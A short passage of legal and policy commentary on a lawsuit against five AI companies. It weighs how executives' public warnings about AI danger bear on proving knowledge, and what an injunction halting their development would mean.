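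The leaders' warnings help the plaintiffs mainly on the test of knowledge. They do not show that any particular model is dangerous, and each company could reply that it had warned about the industry's path, not its own product. If the suit succeeds largely because of the warnings, lawyers at every AI company will advise executives to stop giving them. The public would then know less about the danger, and would be about as poorly informed as bank regulators were in 2007.

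An order against all five companies would also give their leaders much of what they asked for in September, since it would bind the main American competitors at once. It would not bind Chinese developers, and it would halt the work instead of slowing it, so Amodei, who opposes a pause, could fight it without contradicting himself. But a defendant that told the court it cannot stop because the others won't would be making Prince's plea in a case where the others are also defendants.
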